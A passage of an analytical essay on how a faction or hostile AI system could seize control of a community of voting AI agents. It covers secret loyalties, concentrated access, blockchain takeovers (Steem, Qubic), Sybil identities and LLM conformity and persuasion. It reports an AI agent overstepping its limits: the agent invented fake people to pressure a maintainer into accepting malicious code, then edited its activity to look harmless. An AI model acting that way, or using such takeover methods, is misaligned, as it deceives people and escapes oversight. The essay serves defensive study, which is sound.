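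xAI says the company intended none of this. But someone at xAI made the February and May changes deliberately, which shows how easily one person with access can alter what a model tells millions of people. The July episode may be more relevant to a voting community, because apparently nobody planned it. A member whose instructions don't cover a proposal might look up what its developer thinks and vote accordingly, and so might every other member that runs on the same model.

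Users discovered all three episodes quickly because they could extract Grok's instructions, see its searches or notice its odd replies. A member of a voting community would be harder to catch if it published only its votes.

### Exclusive access to the best systems

Forethought expects access to the most capable AI to become more concentrated, both between developers and within them. Training costs are rising beyond what most organisations can pay, a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. Within a company, the leaders might demand unrestricted versions of models that their staff can't use. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees need access.

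Greater capability can make the same voting weight more effective. Suppose that the people who control A have a private version of it that is far better at strategy than anything B, C, D and E can consult. They could use it to predict how the others will vote, find gaps in the rules, and word a proposal so that D overlooks its effects. They could also offer the other members a public version of A as an adviser.

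Here the risk factors reinforce one another. A secretly loyal system could do its best for its beneficiary and deliberately do worse for everyone else, so that the others take bad advice and underestimate what A can do. A group with exclusive access could also use that access to build secret loyalties that less capable auditors can't detect.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April, Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws. But by early May, as Schneier pointed out, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was comparable. Exclusive access to that level of capability lasted only weeks. Forethought would answer that a few months could be decisive once AI is doing most of the research. That is possible, but only if research accelerated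 much more for the leader than for its rivals.

### Rules that developers write into their models

If AI systems take over the work of people who might have refused to assist a coup, developers could try to build systems that also refuse. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into the documents that describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow those rules. The rules would require the model, among other things, to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone create a secret loyalty. The second requirement is necessary because creating a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

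Anthropic has published such a document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and which it uses in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls attention to the document's treatment of refusal. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

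OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In late 2025 it ruled out using OpenAI's models for large-scale manipulation or to erode people's participation in civic processes. That rule covers some of what a faction might do to other voters, but it doesn't address an order from the model's own developer as directly.

In the example community, a rule like Anthropic's would apply when A's director tells A to vote for expelling B and C so that he can decide everything afterwards. A would refuse, and the director would lose the 40 votes he was counting on. But the rule requires A to judge its own controllers. If A judges badly or has goals of its own, it could use the same rule to justify defying a legitimate majority. The rule therefore protects against a faction but weakens protection against a hostile system. It weakens it less if A may only abstain, because a hostile A could then obstruct the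 others but not pass anything on its own authority.

Critics doubt that a company can bind itself with such a text. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's talk of a constitution risks obscuring who holds the power to shape the model and who is accountable for it. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft. That seems right, but if the document is easy to amend, a faction inside the company could rewrite the rule before the next round of training. The constitution also applies only to Claude's mainline, general-purpose models, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A specialised model built to vote or trade on somebody's behalf might have no such rule.

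Testing whether a model complies is also difficult. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like lobbying, and that someone searching for flaws in software may want to repair or exploit them. Some patterns appear only over many conversations, so Forethought wants developers to keep logs and review them afterwards. A secretly loyal model could pass every such test and still make an exception for one person.

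### Whether a leader could do without other people

AI systems need people to build, maintain and retrain them. Gunitsky and Schneier conclude that a ruler who automates his officials comes to depend on a much smaller group of engineers, whose work he can't judge. The engineers decide which warnings reach him, and they could delay data when that would help a rival. The Russian government seems to have faced this dependence in 2022, when IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine. It offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

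A ruler who rents his AI from abroad depends on the supplier instead. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new model Fable. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that autocrats who use AI for surveillance also still need people to carry out coercion, and that these people can shirk, defect or disobey.

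Forethought's argument is about more advanced systems, which would do the engineers' work and control robots in place of soldiers. Such systems could end the dependence on people, but until they arrive, the critics have the better case. Their point should not reassure the majority much, though. If the three engineers who maintain A can withhold its votes until their demands are met, its director is no longer all-powerful, but the other people behind A have gained nothing and must now worry about two factions.

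Filan also asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop a coup. With exclusive access, their AI isn't good enough. With open loyalty, Davidson's answer is that they don't control the relevant machines. A rival's AI could analyse the situation and make recommendations, but it could not command the government's robots. Similarly, B might have the cleverest AI in the community and know exactly what A and D are about to pass, but it would still have only 25 votes. B could persuade D to change sides, and a good adviser would help with that. Capable rivals therefore offer more protection when the faction still needs somebody's consent.

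### Telling a faction from a legitimate controller

Customers usually want an AI system to be loyal. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.5, negotiating a rental on a user's behalf, disclosed the user's budget to the other side. Huang and colleagues trained smaller models to protect the interests of the person they work for, and these models disclosed considerably less. They assume that this person is legitimate, which is harmless when the person is looking for a flat. But A's controllers disagree about who may instruct it, and under the same assumption A would treat whoever is giving the orders as legitimate.

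Counting the controllers on each side can't settle it either. The two large shareholders who together own 70 percent of a system are a minority of its ten owners, yet company law in many places would let them direct it. A director who overrules the other controllers in an emergency may be abusing his position or doing his job. Forethought admits that in a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may know too little to judge.

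A community can avoid part of the problem with rules about conduct. It could forbid secret instructions, whoever gives them, and require several people to approve any order that would change the quota or expel a member. For military AI, Forethought similarly proposes that no single person should command enough systems to stage a coup. Buying systems from several developers and admitting outside auditors would serve a similar purpose. A determined leader might remove such rules, but Forethought expects that many people who would seize power would do so only if it were easy, so even modest obstacles would stop them. It also hopes that powerful people will support the rules while nobody knows who would be in a position to break them.

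Rules about conduct do not stop a minority that acts openly and within the rules. The 28 people who outvoted 72 gave no secret instructions, and A and D each served their own majority faithfully, so an audit for hidden loyalties would clear both systems. To prevent such results, the community would have to change how it turns people's wishes into votes, for instance by letting A split its 40 votes in proportion to what its people want.

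## How a system gains a controlling share of the vote

So far A has had 40 votes, with no explanation of how it got them. If votes depend on something that members own, such as computers or money, a system that wants control has to acquire more of it. If every member has one vote, the system has to become several members or appear to be several.

### Computing power, money and delegates

Under Proof-of-Work, computers compete to add the next block of transactions to the record by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error. A member with 40 percent of the computing power finds about 40 percent of the blocks. When two versions of the record conflict, members continue the one that took more work. A member with more than half of the computing power can therefore extend its own version faster than the others can extend theirs. It can shut out other members' transactions, or reverse its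 own payments and spend the same coins twice. But it keeps this control only as long as it keeps paying for the machines and electricity that maintain its majority.

A large minority can gain an advantage through selfish mining. The miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them when the others are about to catch up, so that the others' recent work goes to waste. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, use a formula by Eyal and Sirer for the share of accepted blocks that such a miner can expect. If the miner has a share $\alpha$ of the computing power, and no other miner ever takes its side in a tie, the formula reduces to

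$$R(\alpha)=\frac{4\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2-\alpha^3}{1-\alpha\,(1+(2-\alpha)\,\alpha)}$$

With 40 percent of the computing power, A would get 48 percent of the blocks. With exactly a third of the power, it would get a third of the blocks, and with less power than that, it would do better to mine honestly.

Under Proof-of-Stake, a member's voting power depends on how many coins it has locked up as a deposit. A member with more than half of all coins would always win a majority vote, but a much smaller share can be enough because many holders never vote. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations whose token holders vote on a blockchain, reports that in September 2021 someone bought 4 percent of Yuan Finance's voting tokens and used them to pass a proposal that gave the buyer control of its governance.

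Voting late can also help a group win. In July 2024 a group acquired tokens of the lending platform Compound through exchanges and voted for a proposal that was very unpopular on Compound's forum. According to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), 82 percent of the votes in favour came in during the last 34 minutes. Compound let people vote with tokens they had just bought, and its other voters had little time to respond. The attack would probably have failed if Compound had accepted only votes against the proposal in the final part of the voting period.

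Delegated Proof-of-Stake adds an election. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works on Steem, a blockchain built around a social network. Coin holders elect 20 of the 21 members of the committee that produces blocks, and 17 members can change almost any rule. Each holder may vote for up to 30 candidates, and all of the holder's coins count toward each one.

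This lets a minority win every seat. Suppose the example community elects a committee of five, any three of whom can decide anything. Each member may give all its votes to each of up to five candidates, but B, C, D and E each support only one candidate of their own. A gives 40 votes to each of five candidates, and all five win because the strongest rival has only B's 25. To win just three seats, A would need slightly more than D's 12 votes. If members had to divide their votes among their candidates, A would need slightly more than 36 to win three seats, which it also has. A fails only if the others combine their 60 votes behind a common list.

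### What 40 percent of the votes is worth

When members vote directly, the Banzhaf index measures how much power their votes give them. It is named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, and it is a member's share of all the cases in which a member's vote decides. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that can pass a proposal, and counts how many of them would fail without member $i$. If that number is $\eta_i$, the index is

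$$\beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

In the example community with a quota of 51, A can pass a proposal with any combination of the others except E alone, which makes 14 combinations. A isn't needed in the two that include B, C and D, because those three have 52 votes together, so A's vote is decisive in the other 12. B's vote is decisive in four combinations: with A, with A and E, with C and D, and with C, D and E. C's and D's votes are also decisive in four each. E's vote is decisive in none, because its 8 votes never turn a losing side into a winning one.

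A has half of the 24 deciding votes, so its share of the power is greater than its 40 percent share of the weight. B has 25 votes but no more power than D, which has 12.

A needs 11 more votes to decide everything alone. Suppose it buys all of E's votes and then three of B's.

| A's votes | Votes bought so far | A's Banzhaf index (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 50 |
| 48 | 8 from E | 50 |
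| 49 | 8 from E, 1 from B | 50 |
| 50 | 8 from E, 2 from B | 70 |
| 51 | 8 from E, 3 from B | 100 |

A's power doesn't change until it has 50 votes. At that point B, C and D can no longer pass anything without it, and one more vote makes it dominant. A community that waited for A to become more powerful would have almost no time left to act. E also has good reason to sell its votes for little in return, because they have never decided anything, even though they bring A most of the way to control.

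A has to gain more votes if it can't take them from others and must acquire new ones. If the community issues new votes and still requires a majority, A needs 21 of them, which would give it 61 out of 121.

The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is rarely true of real voters. If D nearly always agrees with A, the two already decide almost everything. The index is therefore a good guide to what the rules allow, but it doesn't reliably predict who will win.

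### The takeover of Steem

In 2020, control of Steem's committee changed in less than an hour. The company behind the network, Steemit Inc., had received about 20 percent of the coins as its founder's share and had promised not to vote with them. Early that year, Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought the company and its coins. It was unclear whether the promise bound him, so the leading block producers changed the software to stop the company's accounts from voting.

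Li and colleagues used blockchain records to reconstruct the 44-minute operation on 2 March. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts converted coins worth $7,469,573 into voting power. These three and six other accounts gave their votes to a single proxy. Over the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had previously had almost no support, and they won all 20 elected seats. The new committee then lifted the ban on the company's coins, which were immediately used to support the same 20 candidates.

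Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, found eight accounts that had voted identically that day. Three belonged to the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, and the earlier software change had restricted another three. Seven of the eight had never voted before. The smallest number of voters who together accounted for half of the blocks fell from 49 before the takeover to two afterwards.

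Exchanges hold coins for their customers. In The Block's *Tron takeover?*, a member of the Steem community accuses the exchanges of using customers' deposits to vote. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, agreed and called it a "de facto bribe attack", in which customers get convenience and the exchange gets their votes. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that Huobi and Binance denied that anyone had bribed them and withdrew their votes. Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months, and Sun defended the takeover.

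Steem's users tried to regain control. A well-known member published a list of candidates to support, and within a day users cast or delegated votes nearly 40,000 times, a hundred times the usual number. They failed, and on 20 March many of them moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that left out the company's coins.

The sources disagree about whether Sun had bought 20 percent of the coins or, as *SoK* reports, 30 percent. Either share is well below half, but together with the exchanges' coins it was enough because the other voters had scattered their support. More than half of Steem's voters consistently supported fewer than three candidates, although they could have supported 30.

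A lower limit on how many candidates each holder may support would have made the takeover harder. The defenders need to keep four of the 20 elected seats to stop a takeover, while the attacker needs to win 17. If every holder may support only four candidates, the defenders can put all their coins behind each of their four, but the attacker has to spread its coins across 17. Li and colleagues calculate that the attacker would then need 4.25 times as many coins as a united opposition, rather than the same number, as under the existing limit. But the right limit depends on how people vote. When Li and colleagues simulated elections with voters' actual preferences, a low limit gave Steem more protection, but a limit of 30 worked best on another blockchain, EOSIO.

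EOSIO also had a conflict in December 2021. Block.one, the company that launched it, planned to transfer about 6 percent of all coins to another company, and the block producers took away Block.one's control of those coins. No takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance, but Block.one's share was also much smaller than Sun's.

A community could also delay when votes take effect, as Li and colleagues suggest in their study of the takeover. On Steem, a delay of a week would have given users time to organise. But if the delay applied to every vote, the defenders' votes would take effect a day or more after the attacker's, and the new committee needed only nine minutes to change the rules. The delay should therefore apply only to votes from newly deposited coins, so that established voters can respond at once.

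### Whether Qubic ever held a majority of Monero

In August 2025, Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, used them to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy that uses Proof-of-Work. Qubic said it sold the Monero it mined and used the money to pay its miners bonuses and buy back its own tokens. It called the campaign a "51% takeover", and several news outlets repeated the claim.

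Monero's blocks don't show who mined them, so the claim was hard to check. Lee and Kim combined records from Monero's network with traffic from Qubic's mining pool and data gathered by Monero users. They checked the result against keys Qubic later published, which identify its rewards. Qubic had found 23.38 percent of the blocks on average. In some hours its share came close to 50 percent or briefly exceeded it, but it never reached 51 percent over a whole day or week.

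Qubic may have had a majority of Monero's computing power for an hour or two, but the block counts from even its best hours are weak evidence of that. Monero aims for a block every two minutes, or about 30 an hour. A pool with a steady 35 percent of the computing power would, by luck, find more than half the blocks in about 3 percent of all hours.

The campaign failed as a way to earn coins. During the ten periods in which Qubic seems to have mined selfishly, its average share was 28.33 percent, below the third at which selfish mining becomes profitable. Across those periods and the gaps that followed, it earned 4 percent less than it would have by mining honestly. Qubic also undermined its own effort by sometimes mining two competing blocks at the same point in the record.

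Qubic still disrupted Monero. Miners lost more blocks than usual, and conflicts reached further back into the record. Some Monero users tried to reconstruct Qubic's secret blocks and publish them early, until Qubic encrypted its messages and held back part of the data. Lee and Kim think Qubic may have wanted attention more than coins. If it hoped to ruin confidence in Monero, prices don't suggest that it succeeded. Monero's coin was down 1 percent by mid-October, while Qubic's had lost 43 percent.

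A false claim of a majority could do more harm in a community that votes. Davidson argues that coups succeed by convincing everyone that they have already succeeded, and the same applies here. If A announces that it controls 52 votes and the others believe it, they may stop voting or join the winning side. A community can protect itself by publishing who holds how many votes, but on Monero it took months of investigation to work this out.

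### From blockchains to AI systems

People directed both campaigns, and no AI system was seeking control, but the methods don't depend on who uses them. Steem resembles the faction scenario more closely, since one owner and a few allies overrode the network's users.

Kolonin and colleagues don't say where a hostile AI system would get the money for a takeover. Steem also suggests that it might not need any, because the exchanges voted with coins they didn't own. An AI system that manages other people's accounts could do the same. If A looks after the savings of D's owners, and those savings carry D's 12 votes, A can control 52 votes without buying anything. A company that hosts agents for thousands of customers could likewise make all those agents vote the same way, and the customers might never have thought of their agents as having votes.

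Qubic attracted computing power with bonuses, so it may also be possible to rent votes. If votes are weighted by computing power, A could rent machines just for one important ballot. A community could respond by counting only resources that a member has held for some time. This would make a sudden takeover more expensive, but it would also entrench members that are already large.

The speed of the Steem takeover supports the worry that people would be too slow to correct a community of AI systems. But AI systems could also defend a community faster than people can. Steem's defenders were also at a disadvantage because they first had to find one another and agree on a list, while the attacker needed only one proxy to act. B, C and D could prepare by agreeing in advance on how to respond if A tried to take control.

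Hive may be harder to imitate. Its founders could take the whole record with them because anyone can copy a blockchain. If the community's most valuable possession is a shared data centre that A now controls, B, C, D and E can leave but would take very little with them.

### One member with many identities

Suppose the community stops weighting votes and gives each member one vote. A then has 1 of 5 votes. If it registers four extra accounts under invented names, it has 5 of 9 and can decide everything. Accounts that a single actor presents as separate members are called Sybil identities.

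Weighting votes by computing power or money stops a system from gaining votes by opening more accounts, because five accounts with 8 coins each have no more votes than one account with 40. This is the best argument for such rules, although they favor the rich. To keep members from gaining votes through either wealth or extra accounts, a community has to find out who is behind each account.

John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for everyone, an actor can always obtain extra identities, except under conditions that are unrealistic for a large network. Members who know one another only through messages can't tell how many actors are behind the accounts they see.

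Without an authority, members can still test whether each account has its own resources, for instance by giving all accounts a demanding calculation at the same moment. Suppose the original weights in the example community stand for computing power. The test must be easy enough for E, which has 8 units. A has 40 units, so it can pass the test for five accounts at once, exactly the number it needs. If the accounts take the test at different times, A can reuse the same computers to pass it for any number of accounts.

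Douceur also considered letting accepted members vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs three recommendations, an actor with three accepted accounts can admit any number of others.

Copying poses a further problem even if nobody lies. Five copies of A running at the same time, each with its own memory and tasks, might be five genuine members. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss such minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), a paper on what people would owe to AI systems that deserve moral consideration. A mind that can copy itself could multiply far faster than any human population. If each copy had a full vote, elections could go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

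One response is to divide the original's vote among the copies. Making copies would then add no votes, but the division becomes less fair as the copies become less alike. After two years of working for different people, they might disagree about most things and still have a fifth of a vote each. The rule would also penalise people who choose the same product. If B, C and D belong to three separate owners who rent the same model, each owner would get a third of a vote, while A's owner, who uses a rarer model, would keep a whole vote.

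### An agent that invented supporters

An AI agent has already used fake identities to influence a decision. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone could inspect the project's code and propose changes, but a human maintainer had to approve them. The agent created several fake people to press the maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

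AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI doesn't know how far the agent believed the events were real, and it found no resulting harm. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, warns against describing such agents as "going rogue", because in her view people gave them a hacking task and they hacked. That is fair, but nobody had told the agent to invent people, and in some runs agents went beyond the task even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

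The fake people had no votes. They could only make the proposal look popular, and one sceptical person was enough to stop it. In a community with one vote per account, their accounts would have counted towards the result, and no single person might have been able to reject the proposal.

Accounts can also change hands. One of the agents left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. A community that trusts an account for its age or good behavior may therefore be trusting a new user.

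### Deciding who counts as a member

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials as a way to limit fake identities. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then prove to any website that they are a person without revealing which one. To invent four voters, A would need four credentials from real people.

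An AI system might get credentials, since people can sell, lend or lose them, and may obtain several if there are several issuers. Credentials are also only for people, so if every vote requires one, AI systems can vote only through humans. This makes it harder for a hostile system to act alone. But a faction could still buy the votes of people who don't care about the result, and the AI members that might have opposed it would have no votes of their own.

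A softer rule treats an identity check as one sign of trustworthiness among several. *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* gives an illustrative example in which passing such a check alone raises an account's score from 0.5 to 0.6. If votes were weighted by these scores, five unchecked accounts would outvote four checked members by 2.5 to 2.4.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues discuss giving each running AI agent an identifier that leads to information about it, such as which model it uses and who operates it. The community could then see that five accounts are copies of A. It would still need a rule for counting the copies, because identifiers don't limit how many an operator can run. Operators with something to hide would also have a reason to give false information or avoid registering.

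The community could instead give one vote to each owner who is legally responsible for what its systems do. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have to take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them their tasks. Under this rule, A's owner would still have one vote if A made a thousand copies of itself. The rule would also be fair to the three owners who rent the same model.

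Owners can set up shell companies, though, or pay others to pose as owners. The rule also wouldn't catch a secret loyalty shared by systems with different owners. Of these remedies, counting owners works best against a hostile system that copies itself, but it does little against a faction, because the faction's members may be the owners themselves.

All of these methods need someone to issue the credentials or keep the register. Douceur's central authority prevents fake identities only if it is honest and nobody deceives it. If an official registers four invented owners for A, A controls 5 of the 9 votes.

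## How a system sways the other voters

E's 8 votes never decide the outcome in the example community, but E can still get a proposal passed with 60 votes by persuading A and D to support it. A cap on voting weight would not prevent this, because E still has only 8 votes. Language models may be especially open to this kind of influence, because they often change their answers after seeing those of others.

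### Conformity among language models

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to fill a gap in a sentence, for example by choosing a word to describe how a plain-looking soup at a roadside café turned out.

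Each model first filled the gap freely 100 times, which showed how often it used each word. It then chose from four words, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants, who were in fact invented, had all picked a word it used less often. If the model had sometimes used that word itself, one participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Five participants had almost the same effect as ten. With ten, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

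The models were harder to sway towards words they had never used. Ten participants added 30 points to a word close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 to a looser match, and nothing to a word that changed the meaning of the sentence. This suggests that invented supporters can't easily get a model to choose nonsense but may sway it between two defensible options. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suspect that a manipulator could get further through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this. In the example community, A could try to lower the quota from 51 to 40 one vote at a time.

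Conformity was much rarer when questions had one correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed each of twelve openly available models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3 percent of trials when nobody had a group label. The rate rose to 16.7 percent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. Some groups were real, such as model families, but arbitrary "blue" and "green" groups also had this effect.

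In Asch's experiments on people, conformity fell from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent when one other person gave the right answer. Among the models, conformity hardly changed when the dissenter came from the same group as the wrong majority, and it rose to 21.4 percent when the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter to another. Suppose that systems A, C and D run on one model and E on another. If A and C make the same mistake, E's correct objection might make D more likely to follow A and C.

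*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that a model may revise its answer when someone simply asks it to reconsider, so not every changed answer is a sign of conformity. This is less of a problem for Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's results, because they started a new conversation for every answer and the model had no earlier answer to revise.

### Debate and the stubborn member

Members of a real community would also exchange arguments, which could help them correct mistakes. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), debate improved accuracy by 52 percent on logic puzzles of size four and by 32 percent on those of size eight. But *POIROT* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that a single model with good instructions matches the best discussion methods on most reasoning tasks.

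*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) varied the number of debaters from two to six. Larger groups generally did better, but longer debates brought little benefit, because they corrected some mistakes while a misleading consensus could overturn sound arguments. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the majority answer of three agents before and after debate. Debate improved the group's accuracy only a little and consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer.

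*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker model to a debate could leave the group with worse answers than if the models hadn't debated, even though the weaker model wasn't trying to mislead the others.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied an agent that does try. They borrowed a model of opinion change that Friedkin and Johnsen developed for groups of people. In a group where everyone talks to everyone, each ordinary member $i$ ends up with the opinion

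$$b_i=(1-\psi)\,s_i+\psi\,\bar b$$

Here $s_i$ is the member's starting opinion, $\bar b$ is the weighted average opinion in the group, and $\psi$ measures how open the member is to others. The attacker never changes its opinion, so if everyone else is completely open ($\psi=1$), they all end up agreeing with it, however little weight they give it and even if it is no cleverer than they are.

If the others keep some attachment to their starting opinions, the attacker contributes only a share $r$ of the group's final average opinion. In a group of $N$ members who each give the attacker a weight $w$, this share is

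$$r=\frac{1}{N}+\frac{w\,(N-1)\,\psi}{N\,\bigl(1-\psi(1-w)\bigr)}$$

Suppose A is the attacker in a group of five, each of the others gives it a quarter of their attention, and $\psi$ is one half. A's share is then 36 percent, compared with an equal share of 20 percent. If the others can communicate only through A, its share rises to $1/N+\psi(N-1)/N$, or 60 percent. The difference is greater in a group of fifty, where A's share is 4 percent if everyone talks to everyone and divides their attention equally, but 51 percent if all messages go through A.

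A member could gain such a position just by being helpful. If B, C, D and E are busy and rely on A to summarise the discussion, they hear one another's views only through A. Adding more members then offers almost no protection. Abedini and colleagues report that experiments with several families of language models closely matched their theory, and that one stubborn, persuasive agent could take over a group.

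*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) challenges the assumption in such theories that agents average the opinions they see. In 73,080 exchanges, eight small models sometimes moved to a more extreme opinion than any they had seen, or moved away from a peer's opinion. In simulated groups of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, who talked to whom explained almost none of the outcome, which depended on each model's own drift and on how messages were worded. The groups simulated with four of the eight models came to believe false claims with confidence.

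Groups of larger models can drift too. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gave each agent a numerical belief that it updated after every message. When the agents were very easily swayed and started with an average belief of 0.50, groups running on GPT-5.4 stayed at that average, but groups on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and groups on Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. The agents had misread one another's messages, and the errors accumulated in one direction.

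Abedini and colleagues' results suggest watching whoever relays the messages, while Dhayalkar's suggest first checking which way a model drifts when nobody is manipulating it. A community should probably do both. A manipulator that knows which way a model drifts could propose more discussion whenever the drift is in the manipulator's favour.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

A group of stubborn agents can change what everyone else does even if nobody argues. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with the naming game. In each round, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last few rounds and don't know that they belong to a larger group.

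In groups of 24, a single name usually took over within about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. The researchers then started new groups in which every agent already used the same name from a pair, and added committed agents that always used the other name. The "strong" name in each pair was the one that groups starting from scratch settled on more often. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to overturn each convention.

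| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong name | To overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weak name without a committed minority. The figure at the other extreme, 16 of 24, is a majority. These are old models, and the Llama 3 figures come from only three runs with a shorter memory than the others. Still, the range makes it hard to name a percentage below which a committed minority is harmless. In a comparable experiment with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was 25 percent.

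A community could test A, B and C separately, find no bias in any of them, and still get a biased group. When Llama 3.1 agents had no memory of earlier rounds, they chose the two names almost equally often. Their preference for the strong name appeared only by the third interaction, as they reacted to different histories of success and failure.

One objection is that the models might be repeating patterns from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answer that they meant to study how language models behave in an established experiment, not to prove that conventions arise under any conditions. They had repeated the game with random strings as names and with differently worded instructions, and groups still developed a bias. Memorised names are therefore an unlikely explanation, although the models could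 still have recognised the type of game.

A bigger problem with applying the naming results to voting is that the names are arbitrary. An agent loses nothing by switching to another name if its partners do the same, whereas D may lose money if it votes with A. In the *Bayesian Belief Layer* experiments, where agents held opinions and weren't trying to match names, raising the committed share from 5 to 40 percent moved the majority's average opinion smoothly. Sudden reversals may therefore be typical of groups whose members mainly want to agree.

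*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment a little closer to a contested vote. Agents with partly conflicting incentives chose colours on a network and could message one another. One told another that switching to red would "secure the maximum rewards for both of us". GPT-5.6 Sol went against the majority of its neighbours much less often than the other models. This earned it the highest payoff, but the study warns that the same willingness to follow the majority could be undesirable in a swarm of misaligned agents.

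### Persuading the people who vote

A system may also need to win over people who vote or who instruct the AI systems that vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about contested British policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and weren't told whether the persuader was an AI system.

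AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. After 43 of them had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, where people could donate real money from a £1 bonus, AI raised the amount they gave by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for the canvassers.

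The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which were which.

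Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. Suppose eight of the 12 people behind D oppose A's proposal. If A persuaded them at the 48 percent rate, about four would change sides, and D's votes would go to A by eight to four. A human persuader would win over two or three, which might not be enough for a majority.

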